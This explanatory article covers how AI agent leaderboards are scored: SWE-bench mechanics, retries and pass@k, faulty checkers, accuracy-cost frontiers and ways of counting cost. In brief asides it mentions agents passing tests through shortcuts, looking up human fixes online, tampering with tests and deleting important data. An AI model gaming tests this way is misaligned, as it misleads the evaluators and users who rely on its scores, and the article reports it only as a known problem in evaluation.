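# Cost, reproducibility and shortcuts in AI agent leaderboards, and what their scores say about general intelligence

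## How an AI agent gets a score on a leaderboard

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It receives a goal, takes an action such as running a command or opening a web page, gets the result back as text and picks the next action, until it finishes or reaches a set limit. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for what counts as success. A leaderboard ranks agents by the share of a benchmark's tasks they complete, usually called accuracy. Leaderboards exist for software repair, web browsing, data analysis and customer service, among other tasks. People use the scores in product announcements, purchasing decisions and arguments about how close machines have come to general intelligence.

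The percentage depends on the model, but also on how much the agent could spend, the software around the model, luck and the quality of the tests. The easiest way to see where each of these factors affects the score is to follow one task from start to finish.

### From a bug report to a percentage

The task comes from SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for software repair. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from the public history of twelve Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss code. Users report a bug there as an "issue", and a developer answers with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass. Each became a task with a bug report, the code from before the repair, and tests meant to distinguish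 a repaired program from a broken one.

A year later OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of these tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and released 500 acceptable ones as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents one of them as a model of a good task. It concerns `kernS`, a function in the symbolic algebra library SymPy that turns a string of text into an algebraic expression. The bug report contains little more than a few lines of code that pass the string `(2*x)/(x-1)` to the function, and the resulting error, which says that the function used a variable called `kern` before it had a value. Most reports are longer, and the average across the original benchmark is 195 words. The average project has some 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the human repair changed about 33 of those lines.

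The agent works in an environment, which here is its own copy of the project inside a Docker container. The container behaves like a small separate computer with the right versions of Python and the libraries already installed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, gives the container no network connection in its *SWE-bench Verified* set-up. It also deletes any project history from after the bug report, because the agent could otherwise look up the human fix and copy it.

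A model on its own only produces text. The scaffold turns that text into actions, using prompts, tools and control code that carries messages back and forth. Epoch's scaffold is a simple loop. Its prompt contains the bug report, the available tools and the spending limit, and the tools are a command line and programs for viewing and editing files. The official SWE-bench leaderboard accepts anything from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and then review them, so each entry is a combination of a model and a scaffold. For comparing models alone, the same site has a table in which every model runs in the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with only a command line.

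A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. A hypothetical run on the SymPy bug starts with the model sending the scaffold a command to search the project for `kernS`. The scaffold executes the search and returns a file name. The model opens the file, runs the example from the bug report and gets the same crash, which confirms that this is the right place to look. It finds that the code assigns `kern` on one path through the function but not on another. It edits the file, runs the example again, runs some of SymPy's existing tests to check whether the edit broke anything, and signals that it is finished. The log is the full record of these messages, commands and outputs.

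The cost of running an agent grows faster than the number of turns it takes. Models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one, and providers charge by the token. At every turn, the scaffold sends the model the whole conversation so far. If each turn adds *a* tokens, the model has read about *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens after *n* turns. With 1,000 tokens a turn, forty turns come to 820,000 tokens and eighty turns to more than three million. Providers commonly discount text they have recently processed, but the cost still grows faster than the number of turns. This is why people measure inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task, in tokens rather than turns.

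An evaluation caps the tokens, money, time or attempts an agent can use on each task. Epoch AI allows two million tokens of new text and another twenty million of repeated text. After each turn, the scaffold shows the model how much remains, and a model that has exceeded either limit must submit its code as it stands. Epoch AI reports that models hit these limits only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop. A tighter cap would cut off runs that were still making progress, so the failures would partly reflect the cap.

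The agent submits a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. The patch then goes to the evaluation harness, the software that sets up tasks, runs or collects the agents' work, keeps the records and calls the grader. (Some organisations also call the scaffold a "harness".) According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, the official version prepares a container for the task, applies the patch to the code, runs the tests, determines whether the patch resolves the issue and writes a report.

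The grader here is a set of tests that the agent never sees. Some fail on the old code and should pass on the repaired code. For the SymPy task, the key line checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` now returns `2*x/(x - 1)`. The rest passed before the repair and should still pass, to catch a patch that fixes one fault and causes another. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 of these additional tests per task. A patch that fails even one test of either kind scores zero. The tests don't check how the agent arrived at the patch, so an agent can sometimes score by a shortcut, a way to pass the tests without the ability they are meant to measure. A reasonable patch can also fail. Epoch warns models in its prompt to leave the tests alone because a sensible reorganisation of the code, such as renaming a function, can fail tests that expect the old name.

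The last step is an average. Each task contributes one or zero, and

score = 100 × (tasks resolved ÷ tasks attempted).

*SWE-bench Verified* has 500 tasks, so each is worth 0.2 percentage points. In Vals AI's ranking of 1 September 2026, which covers 88 combinations of model and scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first with 97.0% and a DeepSeek model came second with 96.4%. That is a difference of three tasks, 485 against 482.

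An average also doesn't show which tasks an agent solved. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks and publishes the results, groups the 500 tasks by how long human reviewers thought each repair would take a developer, and 455 of them fall under an hour. Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash both scored 79.6% overall, but Sonnet 5 solved 76% of the 42 tasks estimated at one to four hours, while Gemini solved 50%. Gemini made up the difference on the short tasks, which are far more numerous. People could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the two agents are equally good, depending on whether they want one for small fixes or long jobs.

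Vals AI has archived SWE-bench Verified because scores are close to the maximum, and OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 because of leaked and faulty tasks. It is still a good example because so many people have documented how they run it.

### How this differs from a question-and-answer test

In an ordinary test of a language model, the model answers each fixed question in a single reply, and the grader compares the reply with a key. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues tested software repair in nearly this form. A search program chose files that looked relevant and put them in the prompt, and the model wrote a patch without running anything. In the headline result, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. With a mid-range limit on prompt length, the search program picked none of the files that the human repair changed in almost half of the tasks, and the model, unlike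 an agent, could not open others.

A model's accuracy on single questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on long tasks, because each step is another chance to fail. AI as Normal Technology's *New paper*, a blog post on agent evaluation, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that makes dozens of calls to a model, each with an independent 2% chance of going wrong. With fifty calls, the booking succeeds only 36% of the time (0.98 to the fiftieth power). Real agents do somewhat better than this when they notice and correct a mistake, and worse when an early mistake misleads every later step.

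An agent also changes its environment as it works, which a model answering a question does not. If it deletes a file or cancels a booking, it has to continue without that file or booking. Two runs that differ in one early command may therefore face quite different problems ten steps later. Live websites can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

Spending is also large and uneven. In the Vals AI ranking, the average cost per task ranged from about $0.01 to $4.00, and the average time from under two minutes to over an hour. The two leaders, whose accuracy differed by only three tasks, cost $1.29 and $0.10 per task. Developers can also choose to spend more by letting an agent try a task repeatedly, which often raises accuracy.

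Despite these complications, agent runs have one clear advantage, which is that they produce logs that can help explain a result. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question reveals almost nothing about its cause. The log of a failed run may show that the model misunderstood the bug, that a tool crashed, or that the budget ran out one step before the end. The log of a successful run may show that the agent found the answer online. Reading logs is slow because each can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, and most leaderboard entries show readers only the percentage.

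### Who uses the number

Researchers who design agents want to know whether an idea, such as adding a planning stage, improves results when everything else stays the same. A company choosing a product wants the best results on its own work for the money, and has no reason to hold everything else the same. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) calls these two purposes model evaluation and downstream evaluation, and argues that the field had confused them. A researcher may well prefer to leave out dollar prices, because they fall over time and favour firms with economies of scale, but a buyer needs to take them into account. *About HAL*, a statement of purpose for a later leaderboard from the same group, illustrates the buyer's problem by asking what it means if an agent is 1% more accurate but costs ten times as much.

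Developers who announce a model ask the narrower question of whether it beats its predecessor and its rivals. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark has become a standard figure in releases of leading models. Developers mostly run these tests themselves, with their own scaffolds and limits, and Vals AI notes that their methods differ. Scores on the same benchmark may therefore not be comparable between two announcements.

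People who judge risk, whether public officials or a company's safety staff, need to know the most that a system could do. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking severe risks, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of how far its models could act on their own. It paid for the 2024 clean-up partly because impossible tasks made the models look weaker than they were. OpenAI also pointed out that a better scaffold, perhaps one that outsiders build after release, can improve a model's performance. So a risk assessor would want a generous budget and the strongest scaffold available, but a score that depended on either would mislead a buyer.

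Forecasters ask how fast scores are rising and whether the trend leads toward general intelligence, meaning competence across most of what people can do. For that purpose, the test has to stay the same from year to year, and gains have to come from ability rather than bigger budgets or familiarity with the tasks. This is the most ambitious use of the score and the least supported by how the score is produced, because the tasks all involve one kind of work, repairing Python libraries.

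### The two Princeton-led studies

Much of the debate over agent scores goes back to *AI Agents That Matter*, which Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl, Zachary Siegel, Nitya Nadgir and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University released in July 2024 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2025. Agents were then new enough that a cap of $4 per run, set by the developers of one software-repair agent, was notable, and papers that claimed record accuracy seldom reported cost prominently. The researchers thought loose evaluation was feeding hype, as *AI as Normal Technology* explains, and said they wanted to encourage agents that are useful in the real world and not just accurate on benchmarks. Their experiments were small. They re-ran three published coding agents on 164 short programming problems alongside simple alternatives of their own, tried to design a cheaper question-answering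 agent, and examined how other researchers had evaluated agents for web tasks. Based on this work, they argued for controlling cost, keeping some test material away from developers, and using standard procedures that others can repeat.

The second work, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), tries to supply what the first one called for. It presents a shared evaluation harness and a public leaderboard, known as HAL, that reports cost beside accuracy. The preprint came out in October 2025, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2026. Kapoor and Stroebl led the work, and their 29 co-authors, who again include Narayanan, came from Princeton, several other universities, Microsoft Research and Amazon. The team made 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, for about $40,000,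 or a little under $2 a run. They did so many runs themselves partly because earlier results were hard to compare. Four or more of the chosen models had been tested with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. The harness spreads runs over hundreds of rented machines, which cuts the time from weeks to hours, and records every model call and its price. The team also released the logs, about 2.5 billion tokens, so that others could check what the agents had done. The models have dated quickly, and GPT-5, one of the strongest of the nine, ranked 67th of 88 in the Vals AI ranking a year later.

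## How repeated attempts raise accuracy, and how to compare agents by accuracy and cost

A developer can raise an agent's score without changing the model by letting it attempt each task several times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one of several runs may succeed where a single run would have failed. How much this helps depends on how difficulty varies between tasks and on whether there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Extra attempts also cost money, so an agent can rank higher on accuracy simply because its developer spent more on running it.

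### Retrying with a checker

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a checker, such as a set of tests the agent may run, recognises a correct answer without error. The agent stops at its first success, or after *k* attempts if none succeeds. It fails overall only if every attempt fails, so

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

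The agent always makes a first attempt. It makes a second only if the first failed, which has probability 1 − *p*, and a third only if both failed, which has probability (1 − *p*)². Adding these up as far as the *k*th attempt gives

expected number of attempts = (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p.

With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 5, the agent succeeds 83% of the time and makes 2.8 attempts on average. Dividing the expected attempts by the chance of success gives 1/*p*, or 3.3 attempts per solved task, whatever the value of *k*. In this ideal case, allowing more retries solves more tasks without changing the average cost per solved task.

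Researchers call the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds pass@k. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimated it by making *N* attempts at each task, with *N* at least as large as *k*, and counting the *C* that succeeded. The estimate for a task is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − (groups of k drawn from the N − C failures) ÷ (groups of k drawn from all N attempts).

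Suppose an agent succeeds in three of ten attempts. Of the 252 possible groups of five attempts, 21 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. Using the observed success rate of 30% in the earlier formula gives 83%. Estimates made this way are too low on average because 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* flattens as *p* rises, so overestimating *p* raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

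Because of the same flattening, retrying raises accuracy less in practice than the simple formula suggests. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and no chance on the rest. Its accuracy with one attempt is 30%, as before. With five attempts it solves 99% of the feasible half and none of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 49% instead of 83%. It also uses all five attempts on every task it can't solve, which raises the average to 3.3 attempts per task. That is 6.7 attempts per solved task, twice as many as with single attempts.

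Real tasks are uneven in this way. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculated that ten attempts would find a correct answer to 96% of the problems if all were equally hard. The figure calculated from the measured success rates is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding another model has limited benefit, since models tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of this model and Google's Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80.

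Brown and colleagues found similar unevenness with agents. They ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct in an agent scaffold on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the software-repair benchmark limited to repairs that change a single file. It solved 15.9% of the tasks with one run each. With 250 runs per task, at least one run succeeded on 56% of the tasks, more than the 43% that was then the record for a single attempt. If each run had had a 15.9% chance of success on every task, 27 runs per task would have been enough to solve 99% of them.

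Across several benchmarks, Brown and colleagues found that pass@k kept rising with more attempts, but slowly. Over wide ranges, each tenfold increase in attempts added a roughly similar number of percentage points. They could often approximate the curve by exp(*a* × *k*^*b*), with *a* and *b* fitted to the data. Tasks of uneven difficulty would produce such a curve, because each increase in attempts lets the model solve a few more of the tasks on which it rarely succeeds.

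The 56% also depends on an unusually good checker, because a task counts as solved if any of the 250 patches passed the benchmark's own hidden tests. A programmer with a new bug report has no such tests and must choose one patch some other way, so 56% is an upper limit on what the same 250 runs would achieve in practice.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Most available checkers are less reliable. A program can pass every test and still be wrong in a case that the tests don't cover. Let the checker accept a correct answer with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*. On any attempt, the agent then produces a correct answer that passes with probability *a* = *tp*, and an answer of either kind that passes with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a correct answer after up to *k* attempts is

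(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k).

As *k* grows, this rises toward *a*/*s*, the share of passing answers that are correct, but never exceeds it. With *p* = 0.3, a checker that accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones lowers accuracy after five attempts from 83% to 73%, and more attempts can raise it to at most 81%. On a harder task with *p* = 0.05, the same checker limits accuracy to 34%, because wrong answers far outnumber right ones.

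*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and on a second set of simple programming tasks. Each set has a stricter version with the same problems and many more tests. The paper used the original tests as the checker and the stricter ones to decide whether a passing program was correct. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. Even with unlimited retries, several of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a much stronger model.

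They also calculated the best number of attempts when a faulty program that passes the checker does harm. A correct program earned one point, and a faulty one that passed lost between zero and eight. Once faulty programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free. For a weak model and a heavy penalty, it could be zero. An agent that stops once a program passes finishes most easy problems early, so its later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be faulty.

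No general rule works well for choosing how many attempts to run or how much to spend on checking them. Iyengar tested several rules on published results from seven benchmarks, and each fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best choice in hindsight in at least one setting. Estimating *p*, *t* and *f* from a small trial with known answers, then choosing the plan with the best predicted result, came within 0.8 points of the best choice.

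### Voting without a checker

An agent without a checker can make several attempts and submit the most common answer, a method called majority voting. It works only if the right answer is the most common one. On a task with two possible answers and a 60% chance of the right one, a vote over five attempts is correct 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, that falls to 32%. On a benchmark split equally between these two kinds of task, the agent would score 50% with or without the vote. Voting would also mean paying for five attempts at every task, since the agent has no signal to stop early.

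On the mathematics problems mentioned above, Brown and colleagues found that going from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem raised the share with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. When one answer had to be chosen by majority vote or by a model trained to score answers, the same increase raised accuracy from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. Correct answers that turn up once in a thousand attempts don't affect which answer is the most common. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports substantial gaps between pass@16 and majority voting for three small models on geometry problems, and much of the gap remained with a trained selector.

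Other language models can partly substitute for a checker by judging the answers, but they tend to miss the same errors. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Voting is also harder to use with agents because it needs answers that can match exactly, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, and two correct patches for the same bug may be quite different.

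### The HumanEval experiment

If extra attempts raise an agent's accuracy, a new agent design may score well simply because it makes more of them. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues tested this possibility on HumanEval in the spring of 2024. Each problem description includes a few example tests, which an agent can use to check its answers, and separate tests determine the score.

The three published agents had all reported high scores and had public code. Each combines repeated attempts with planning, reflection or debugging. When a program fails the example tests, LDB goes through the program's execution to find the fault. Reflexion has the model write down why its solution was wrong before it tries again. LATS explores several possible solutions as branches of a tree.

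The researchers compared them with three strategies that have little more than the repeated attempts:

- **Retry** calls the same model up to five times and stops when a program passes the example tests. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, stays at zero, where the output still varies slightly between calls.
- **Warming** does the same but raises the temperature, from zero on the first attempt to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two, so that the attempts differ more.
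- **Escalation** starts with a cheap model and passes the problem to a more expensive one after each failure, in the order Llama-3 8B, GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and GPT-4.

They ran each agent five times on all 164 problems. The results below are averages over those runs, at April 2024 prices.

| Agent | Accuracy | Cost for 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
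| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

The best published agent was not significantly more accurate than warming. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. Even a single call to GPT-4 did about as well as LATS or Reflexion.

If GPT-4 had had the same 89.6% chance on every problem, the formulas imply that five attempts and a perfect checker would have solved practically all of them. The table shows only 93.2% for warming, so the remaining failures must come from problems the model could rarely solve or from wrong programs that passed the example tests. Retrying cost only about 1.3 times as much as a single attempt because most problems needed just one. Escalation scored below GPT-4 alone even though GPT-4 was its last resort. The researchers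 attribute this to programs from the cheaper models that passed the example tests, which kept those problems from reaching GPT-4, and then failed the final tests.

Papers on new agents had attributed the agents' gains to planning, reflection and debugging. Kapoor and colleagues knew of none that had compared its agent with retrying, warming or escalation on this benchmark. Without that comparison, a reader can't separate the effect of reflecting on a mistake from the effect of trying again. This matters even to researchers who don't care about money. A higher score from an agent that makes ten calls to a model is little evidence that its design helps, unless the agent beats a simple strategy that also makes ten calls.

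Planning and reflection may still be useful despite these results. HumanEval problems are short, and GPT-4 already scored near 90% on them, so a better design could improve the score only slightly. The researchers said that such techniques might help on harder work such as SWE-bench. They repeated the test with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from June 2023, partly because newer versions might have seen the problems in training, and got similar results. All of these models are now old, and later ones may make better use of reflection.

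Some evidence from harder tasks suggests that agents benefit from checking their work. In logs from three benchmarks on the HAL leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found that runs were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed when the agent explicitly verified a result, for instance by writing tests. This is only a correlation, and agents may find it easier to verify their work on easier tasks, so a controlled comparison at equal cost would be more convincing.

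### Constructing the accuracy-cost frontier

Plotting agents on a graph of accuracy against cost is easier than comparing every pair at equal cost. An agent is on the accuracy-cost frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, if no other option is cheaper and at least as accurate, or more accurate at the same cost or less. Someone who cares only about accuracy and cost can ignore the agents off the frontier. The choice among those on it depends on how much a correct answer is worth.

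The options include mixtures. Suppose agent A scores 40% at $0.10 per task, and agent B scores 60% at $0.50. A user can send a random share *q* of tasks to B and the rest to A. Over many tasks,

average cost = 0.10 + 0.40q, and average accuracy = 40% + 20% × q.

As *q* goes from zero to one, the mixture moves along the straight line from A to B. At *q* = 0.625, it costs $0.35 and scores 52.5%. An agent C that scores 48% at $0.35 is therefore off the frontier, even though neither A nor B beats it on both measures. The user could match C's 48% for $0.26 by sending 40% of tasks to B.

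In the HumanEval results, a single attempt by GPT-4 is in C's position. It scored 89.6% for $1.93. Sending 76% of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would cost the same and score about 91.2%.

HAL's graphs also include the option of using no agent, which has 0% accuracy and costs nothing. Because the frontier starts at that point, it always includes the agent with the most accuracy per dollar, however low its accuracy. A model that solves 5% of tasks for almost nothing may therefore be on the frontier and still be useless to anyone who needs most tasks done. The frontier also always includes the most accurate agent, however much it costs.

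The mixing argument applies only to averages, so it doesn't help someone with a single important task. Each point on the graph is also an estimate, so chance can put an agent on or off the frontier when the differences between agents are small.

### What the frontier shows for recent agents

Repeated attempts by a cheap model can compete with one attempt by an expensive one. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct five attempts at each task, for $10.80 in total, and at least one attempt succeeded on 29.6% of tasks. With one attempt per task in the same scaffold, GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The comparison favours DeepSeek because the hidden tests were used to identify its successful attempts at no cost, while the other two models had only one attempt. A fair comparison would include the cost and errors of whatever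 method chooses among the five patches.

HAL avoids this problem by scoring the one result an agent submits. Kapoor and colleagues found that the most expensive model they ran on each of HAL's nine benchmarks was on the frontier in only one. The most expensive model can be on the frontier only if it is more accurate than every cheaper one, so in the other eight benchmarks a cheaper model was at least as accurate. Claude Opus 4.1, which cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, was on the frontier in one of the eight benchmarks on which the team ran it. GPT-5, which cost $1.25 and $10, was on the frontier in four of nine.

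On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest per token, was there most often, on seven of nine benchmarks. As explained above, some of those appearances may reflect its very low price more than useful accuracy. The choice between higher accuracy and lower cost can be close. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

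The widest price gap in HAL's headline results is on Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on website tasks. Running the whole benchmark cost $171 for GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold and $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 in the BrowserUse scaffold. That is nine times as much, yet their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Because the agents differ in both model and scaffold, these results can't show how much each contributed to the gap. The rankings also depend on whether one counts dollars or tokens, because model prices vary so much.

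Records from 2026 isolate the scaffold better. *CocoaBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 153 everyday digital tasks, most of which combine searching the web, interpreting images and writing code. In one, the agent has to work out the final price of a shopping order. A script checks the final answer, and by default each run may last up to 30 minutes and 50 turns. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, included the results in a public collection of evaluation records that keeps costs and settings with the scores. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the model in every case, they were:

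| Scaffold | Accuracy | Total cost | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 45.1% | $111.40 | 378 seconds |
| OpenClaw | 45.1% | $166.30 | 502 seconds |
| Cocoa-Agent | 36.6% | $342.40 | 597 seconds |

Codex and OpenClaw solved the same number of tasks, but OpenClaw cost about 50% more. Cocoa-Agent, which the benchmark's designers kept simple to compare models, cost three times as much as Codex and solved fewer tasks. A ranking by accuracy alone would show a tie at the top, and a ranking of models would show a single entry for GPT-5.4.

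The cheaper scaffold isn't always better, though. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw scored 34.0% for $300.60 and Claude Code scored 25.5% for $194.50. Choosing between them means deciding whether 8.5 percentage points are worth about $106. Both are off the overall frontier, since GPT-5.4 in Codex is more accurate and costs less than either. *CocoaBench* reports that Codex offers the best balance and that no other agent has a clear offsetting advantage.

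### Designing for accuracy and cost together

Developers can also consider accuracy and cost together while they design an agent, instead of maximising accuracy first and checking the cost later. Kapoor and colleagues tried this in *AI Agents That Matter* with HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Their agent wrote a search query, read the passages it found, and used them to write another query. It succeeded if it retrieved all the articles needed for the answer.

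They started from DSPy, a software tool that improves prompts automatically by adding worked examples. The examples raise accuracy, but they also raise the cost of each question because the model has to read them every time. DSPy's standard methods included up to eight examples per prompt and ignored their length. The team's alternative searched for settings that gave high accuracy with short prompts. It varied how many examples to include and which ones, whether to add formatting instructions, and the temperature of each step. The search used 100 questions, and the researchers then tested the resulting agents five times on 200 others.

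With GPT-3.5, joint optimisation reduced the running cost by 53% compared with the standard DSPy methods. Accuracy was 50.9%, against 49.5% and 47.0% for the two standard versions. With Llama-3-70B, the running cost fell by 41%, and accuracy was 60.1%, against 61.7% and 62.2%. The researchers describe accuracy as maintained, which is reasonable for differences this small on 200 questions, although the Llama agent may have lost a point or two. Another search might also have found a better or worse design, and the averages don't capture this because the team repeated only the test of each finished design, not the search that produced it.

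The search itself costs money, and whether it pays depends on how often people use the agent. If a design has a one-off cost *F* and a running cost *v* per question, its total cost for *n* questions is *F* + *vn*. The optimised design becomes cheaper than the standard one when

n > (extra one-off cost) ÷ (saving per question).

With GPT-3.5, the search for joint optimisation cost $2.71, while the simpler DSPy method cost $0.03 to set up. Joint optimisation saved about $0.0021 per question, so it recovered its extra setup cost after about 1,275 questions. With Llama-3-70B this took 1,332 questions, and the researchers give 1,350 as a round number for both models. DSPy's more elaborate method cost $2.70 to set up with GPT-3.5 and $4.82 with Llama-3-70B. Compared with that method, joint optimisation recovered its extra setup cost after about nine questions with GPT-3.5 and was cheaper from the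 start with Llama-3-70B, where its search cost $3.84.

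## What to count as cost when prices keep changing

The comparisons so far have mostly measured cost in dollars, at the providers' prices at the time. For the HAL leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues used the prices of 24 September 2025. They note that OpenAI had cut the price of its o3 model by 80% since its release. Such a cut can move an agent onto the accuracy-cost frontier even though its behavior hasn't changed. Tokens and computation are steadier measures than dollars, but they measure different things.

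### Comparing models and choosing products

*AI Agents That Matter* distinguishes model evaluation, for researchers, from downstream evaluation, for buyers. The distinction affects which measure of cost to use. Buyers need current prices, but a researcher testing a new model architecture can hold training computation constant, so that extra computation can't explain any gain.

A benchmark designed for researchers can therefore mislead buyers. Kapoor and colleagues showed this with NovelQA, which tests how well language models handle very long texts. It has 5 to 100 questions on each novel, and the novels run from 50,000 to over a million words. A long-context model reads the whole novel, while retrieval-augmented generation searches it for relevant passages and gives the model only those. The two approaches were about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much in NovelQA's format, which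 supplies the novel once, followed by all the questions. But people usually ask questions one at a time, and retrieval was then more than 20 times cheaper because the long-context model had to process the novel again for each question.

For example, suppose a novel is 200,000 tokens long, a reader has ten questions about it, and retrieval selects 10,000 tokens of passages for each. Retrieval then uses 100,000 input tokens in total. The long-context model uses twice as many (200,000) if the questions arrive together and 20 times as many (two million) if they arrive separately.

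Discounts for cached (recently processed) text would narrow the gap. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study of what benchmarks cost to run, puts cached tokens at around a tenth of the normal price. At that rate, the ten separate questions would cost the same as 380,000 full-price tokens, and retrieval would be 3.8 times cheaper instead of 20 times. But the cache may last only a few minutes, so someone who asks one question each evening would still pay full price.

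### What each measure leaves out

**Dollars** show what an agent costs a buyer to run, but they are a poor guide to its efficiency because prices also reflect competition, discounts and business strategy. Providers may charge different amounts for the same model, and some prices may be too low to last. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) quotes May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, who expects developers to raise prices when they go public.

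**Tokens** measure how much text a model processed, and the count for a finished run doesn't change when prices do. They work well for comparing two scaffolds around the same model, but can mislead in comparisons between models, because a token from a large model counts the same as one from a small model. On HAL, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollars in only one, CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Opus used relatively few tokens for its accuracy, but it cost 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash per token read and almost 190 times as much per token written. Providers also count tokens differently, so raw totals from different providers aren't strictly comparable.

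**Computation** reflects the physical resources a model uses more closely than price does, and it leaves out the provider's profit margin. Outsiders often can't measure it, so they use stand-ins such as the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. The French developer Mistral promoted its Mixtral 8x7B model with a chart of accuracy against active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the chart made Mixtral look about as expensive to run as Meta's Llama 2 13B. In June 2024, the provider Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral as for Llama 2 13B.

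**Elapsed time** matters to someone waiting for a result, and it can conflict with the other measures. In the earlier retry example, the agent averaged 2.8 attempts because it stopped at its first success. Running all five permitted attempts at once would cost more but take about as long as the slowest one. Time is also hard to measure fairly. HAL doesn't report it because the team ran so many agents in parallel that providers' rate limits could have delayed some of them. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of research on agent costs, adds that long conversations and successive model calls cause delays that don't appear in the token bill.

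**Human supervision** is often the cost that matters most to an employer, but most agent benchmarks leave it out because the agent works alone. This can make an agent look less useful than it is. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on difficult programming problems from 0% to over 86%. Leaving out supervision can also make an agent look too cheap if someone has to check everything it does. Measuring supervision is expensive, and the result depends on the supervisor's skill. Liu and Li recommend recording risk separately, because an agent can delete important data while using very few tokens.

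### Publishing token counts

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the number of tokens an agent read and wrote, alongside the dollar cost. Anyone can then recalculate the cost at current prices, and the team built a simple web page for doing so. With cached text counted separately, the calculation is

cost = (new tokens read × their price) + (cached tokens read × their price) + (tokens written × their price).

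A single token total isn't enough, because providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. The table compares two hypothetical agents, first at the GPT-5 prices on HAL and then at the Claude Opus 4.1 prices.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Tokens written | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Total tokens | 510,000 | 260,000 |
| Cost at $1.25 (read) and $10 (written) per million | $0.73 | $0.85 |
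| Cost at $15 (read) and $75 (written) per million | $8.25 | $7.50 |

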